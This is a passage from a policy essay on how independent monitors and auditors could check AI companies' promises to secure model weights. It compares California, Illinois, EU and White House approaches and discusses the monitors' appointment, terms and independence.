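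The government could publish a short statement that the monitor had reviewed 20 promises by June 30 and found ten unmet: three on staff access, four on outgoing traffic and three on the cloud provider. Customers could then ask the company why it had called its weights safe, and investors could ask what the repairs would cost.

A perfect score would not prove the announcement true, because a skilled attacker might still get past all 20 controls. An outsider could reasonably believe only that the company had the promised controls on June 30. That knowledge would still be useful to other governments. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote predicts that many governments will want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its deployment. They may want similar assurance about security, and those that trust the monitor could rely on its published verdict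 instead of inspecting the company themselves.

The verdict would also help an attacker decide where to look until the company makes repairs. The government could reduce this risk by giving the company 90 days to fix the problems before publication. If ten controls were missing in June and the company fixed eight, the statement could give those numbers without identifying the two still overdue. The deadline would have to be firm, or a company could keep a bad finding secret by never making the repairs.

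Public verdicts would also encourage companies to make fewer and vaguer promises. A company that makes 20 precise promises risks 20 public failures, and it could avoid almost all of that risk by promising only to take "reasonable precautions." Officials would therefore need to insist on specific promises and publish them alongside the verdicts.

### California publishes the promises

California's SB 53 is closest to a public agreement with private reports, but it does not require any monitor to write reports. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that large developers must publish frameworks describing how they secure unreleased weights and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. According to ZwillGen, they must also disclose whether outside evaluators took part in those assessments, and may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

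The Carnegie report calls this approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies can check what they say. The report adds that the state still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should also let agencies set standards and hold companies to them. The group is right that disclosure alone is not enough, because a company can commit to modest safety practices that are easy to follow.

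In September 2026 California passed two laws to help create a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, CIO Dive reports. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that AB 1405 bars unregistered firms from auditing AI, and that Virginia is studying whether to license such firms. The California laws seem to regulate auditors without requiring AI companies to hire one.

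### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's new AI safety act is the first to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 1, 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission a yearly audit of their compliance with the act. The act requires them to follow their own published frameworks, including the parts on securing model weights.

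If the company in the example had put its 20 controls in its framework, the auditor should notice that ten are missing. The text the Illinois General Assembly passed requires the auditor to report whether the company has "substantially complied" and to describe and explain any material deviations. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, so the public gets something close to a verdict on each promise.

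However, the company chooses the redactions, on much the same grounds as in California, and has to explain them only as far as the concerns behind them allow. It could plausibly cite cybersecurity to black out the description of every missing control. Hiding the auditor's overall conclusion would be much harder to justify, so readers would probably learn that something was wrong but not how much.

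State officials in Illinois might learn little more than the public. The company sends them the redacted copy, and if they request access to the report, it may redact that too. CFIUS officials, by contrast, can read a monitor's full report, though the public sees none of it. Unless the state officials obtain the full text some other way, perhaps in a lawsuit, nobody outside the company and its auditor could tell whether the redactions were honest.

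The act also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about how well a company follows its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The company in the example might have had that defence on the day of its announcement, but it would struggle to use it if it repeated the claim after reading the auditor's report. The maximum penalty for a first violation is only $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered.

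By January 2029, and every year after that, an Illinois state agency must send legislators and the governor anonymous, combined figures on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts the theft of a model's weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, as California's law does. If the final law keeps that definition, a foreign state could steal a model's weights without the theft appearing in the figures.

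### The European code and the White House accord

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft throughout a model's life. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final version kept a requirement for independent external evaluation, despite earlier discussions about dropping it.

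An evaluator would need a more specific standard than "adequate" to judge a company's defences. A reader would also need to know whether the evaluator had examined the model's security or only its behaviour.

The public would learn least from the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026. The companies are due to hire auditors by December 31, but Stan reports that they have set no date for the auditors to finish. The commitments with deadlines do not include publishing the auditors' findings. Duball reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

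In January, the company in the example could therefore truthfully advertise that it had an independent auditor, even if the auditor had not examined any controls. A careful customer should ask what the auditor has finished checking.

### Proposals for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes going further than any of these rules. It calls for continuing, rigorous checks of AI companies' safety and security claims, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". It notes that most outside assessments of these companies use only public information and products, and warns that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of those that use private information.

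The company could make the example look better by inviting the auditor after it had repaired the worst problems, restricting the review to its best data center, or publishing the result only if it was good. A verdict is much harder to manipulate if it includes the date of the review, what the auditor examined and what the company refused to show.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, needs records made at the time of the events as well as truly independent verification. If an auditor asks in December who copied the model weights in March, an automatic log made in March could show who did, but a list that employees compiled from memory in December would be nearly worthless. The records also have to be hard to alter, since an intruder or a nervous manager might try to change them.

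CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the same bill. Companies with good security have reason to support such audits, because competitors with weaker security can currently make the same claims.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more cautious about the methods, calling it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. These worries matter less when an auditor only has to check whether a promised control exists.

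### Who appoints and pays the monitor

Publishing a monitor's verdict helps only if people have reason to believe it. Suppose half of the companies that claim to have their promised controls actually have them, and the monitor approves all of those. If the monitor catches four in five of the companies without the controls, an approved company has an 83 percent chance of having them. If the monitor catches only two in five, the chance is about 63 percent, not much better than the 50 percent before anyone checked.

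Illinois lets the company choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The main advantage of letting the company choose is that it understands its own systems and can find people with the right skills. The auditor may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again.

Alternatively, the government could choose the monitor and bill the companies, which would make the monitor less dependent on them. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its law, so a levy would be practical. But officials might choose a cheap or politically friendly firm over a good one.

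The Transparency Coalition expects auditors to do their work properly to protect their reputations, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But fear of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving them. Concern for reputation would probably do less to discipline a monitor of model weights, because a thief might use a stolen copy for years without anyone learning of the theft.

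### How long the monitor serves

A monitor would not have to worry about renewal if it were appointed for a single five-year term and the company could not dismiss it without the government's consent. Illinois requires companies to retain an auditor each year but sets no minimum term, so a company could apparently replace a harsh auditor after one report.

Long terms also have a drawback, because familiarity can make a monitor lenient. But changing monitors often would create a security risk, because each firm that leaves knows the company's defences. If six companies changed firms every year, outsiders would have studied their defences up to 36 times in six years, compared with 12 times under five-year terms. A long term with occasional surprise checks by a different team therefore seems better than yearly changes.

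### A duty to correct false statements

In the example, the monitor knows that the company's public claim lacks support. The agreement could require the monitor to tell the company and the government, and the company would then have five days to withdraw the claim. If the company refused, the government would publish a correction. The best argument for this rule is that people may take a monitor's silence as approval.

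The main argument against this duty is that the monitor could end up editing the company's advertising, and disputes over words like "safe" could take time away from checking the controls. To limit this risk, the duty should cover only factual claims about matters the monitor has examined. A correction need not help an attacker much, because the company could say that it no longer stands by its statement about theft by foreign governments without describing any weakness.

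The monitor's staff would need protection if their firm or the government ignored a false claim. Illinois protects employees who report violations to state or federal authorities, but the definition of employees in the earlier text covers those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents and does not clearly include an outside auditor's staff.

### Access for Congress

Congress could check whether officials act on an unfavorable report. The president's appointees might prefer not to embarrass a company they had praised, but the relevant committees have members of both parties. A senator who had read the report could ask the chief executive at a public hearing whether every promised control was in place.

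However, every additional reader might leak the report. The law could limit full access to a few members and staff with security clearances, and give everyone else in Congress only the verdict on each promise. Most members could still see from the verdicts that, for example, a repair was a year overdue.

### Protection against political pressure

An administration could suppress a bad finding about a company it favours, or leak one about a company it dislikes. Under the September accord, the Director of National Intelligence, a presidential appointee, leads the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. A monitor would be harder to pressure if officials could dismiss them only for specific reasons, such as misconduct or negligence.

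Strong protection also makes a bad monitor harder to remove. Voters can hold a president responsible for national security, but they can't vote out a monitor who exaggerates minor faults or misses serious ones. A reasonable compromise would let officials dismiss the monitor if they publish their reasons and send the unfinished findings to Congress.

Fixed publication dates would help even if the monitor had little independence. If the law required a verdict on every company by June 30, people would notice if one were missing. Officials could still postpone a verdict for security reasons, but they would have to announce the delay and set a new date.
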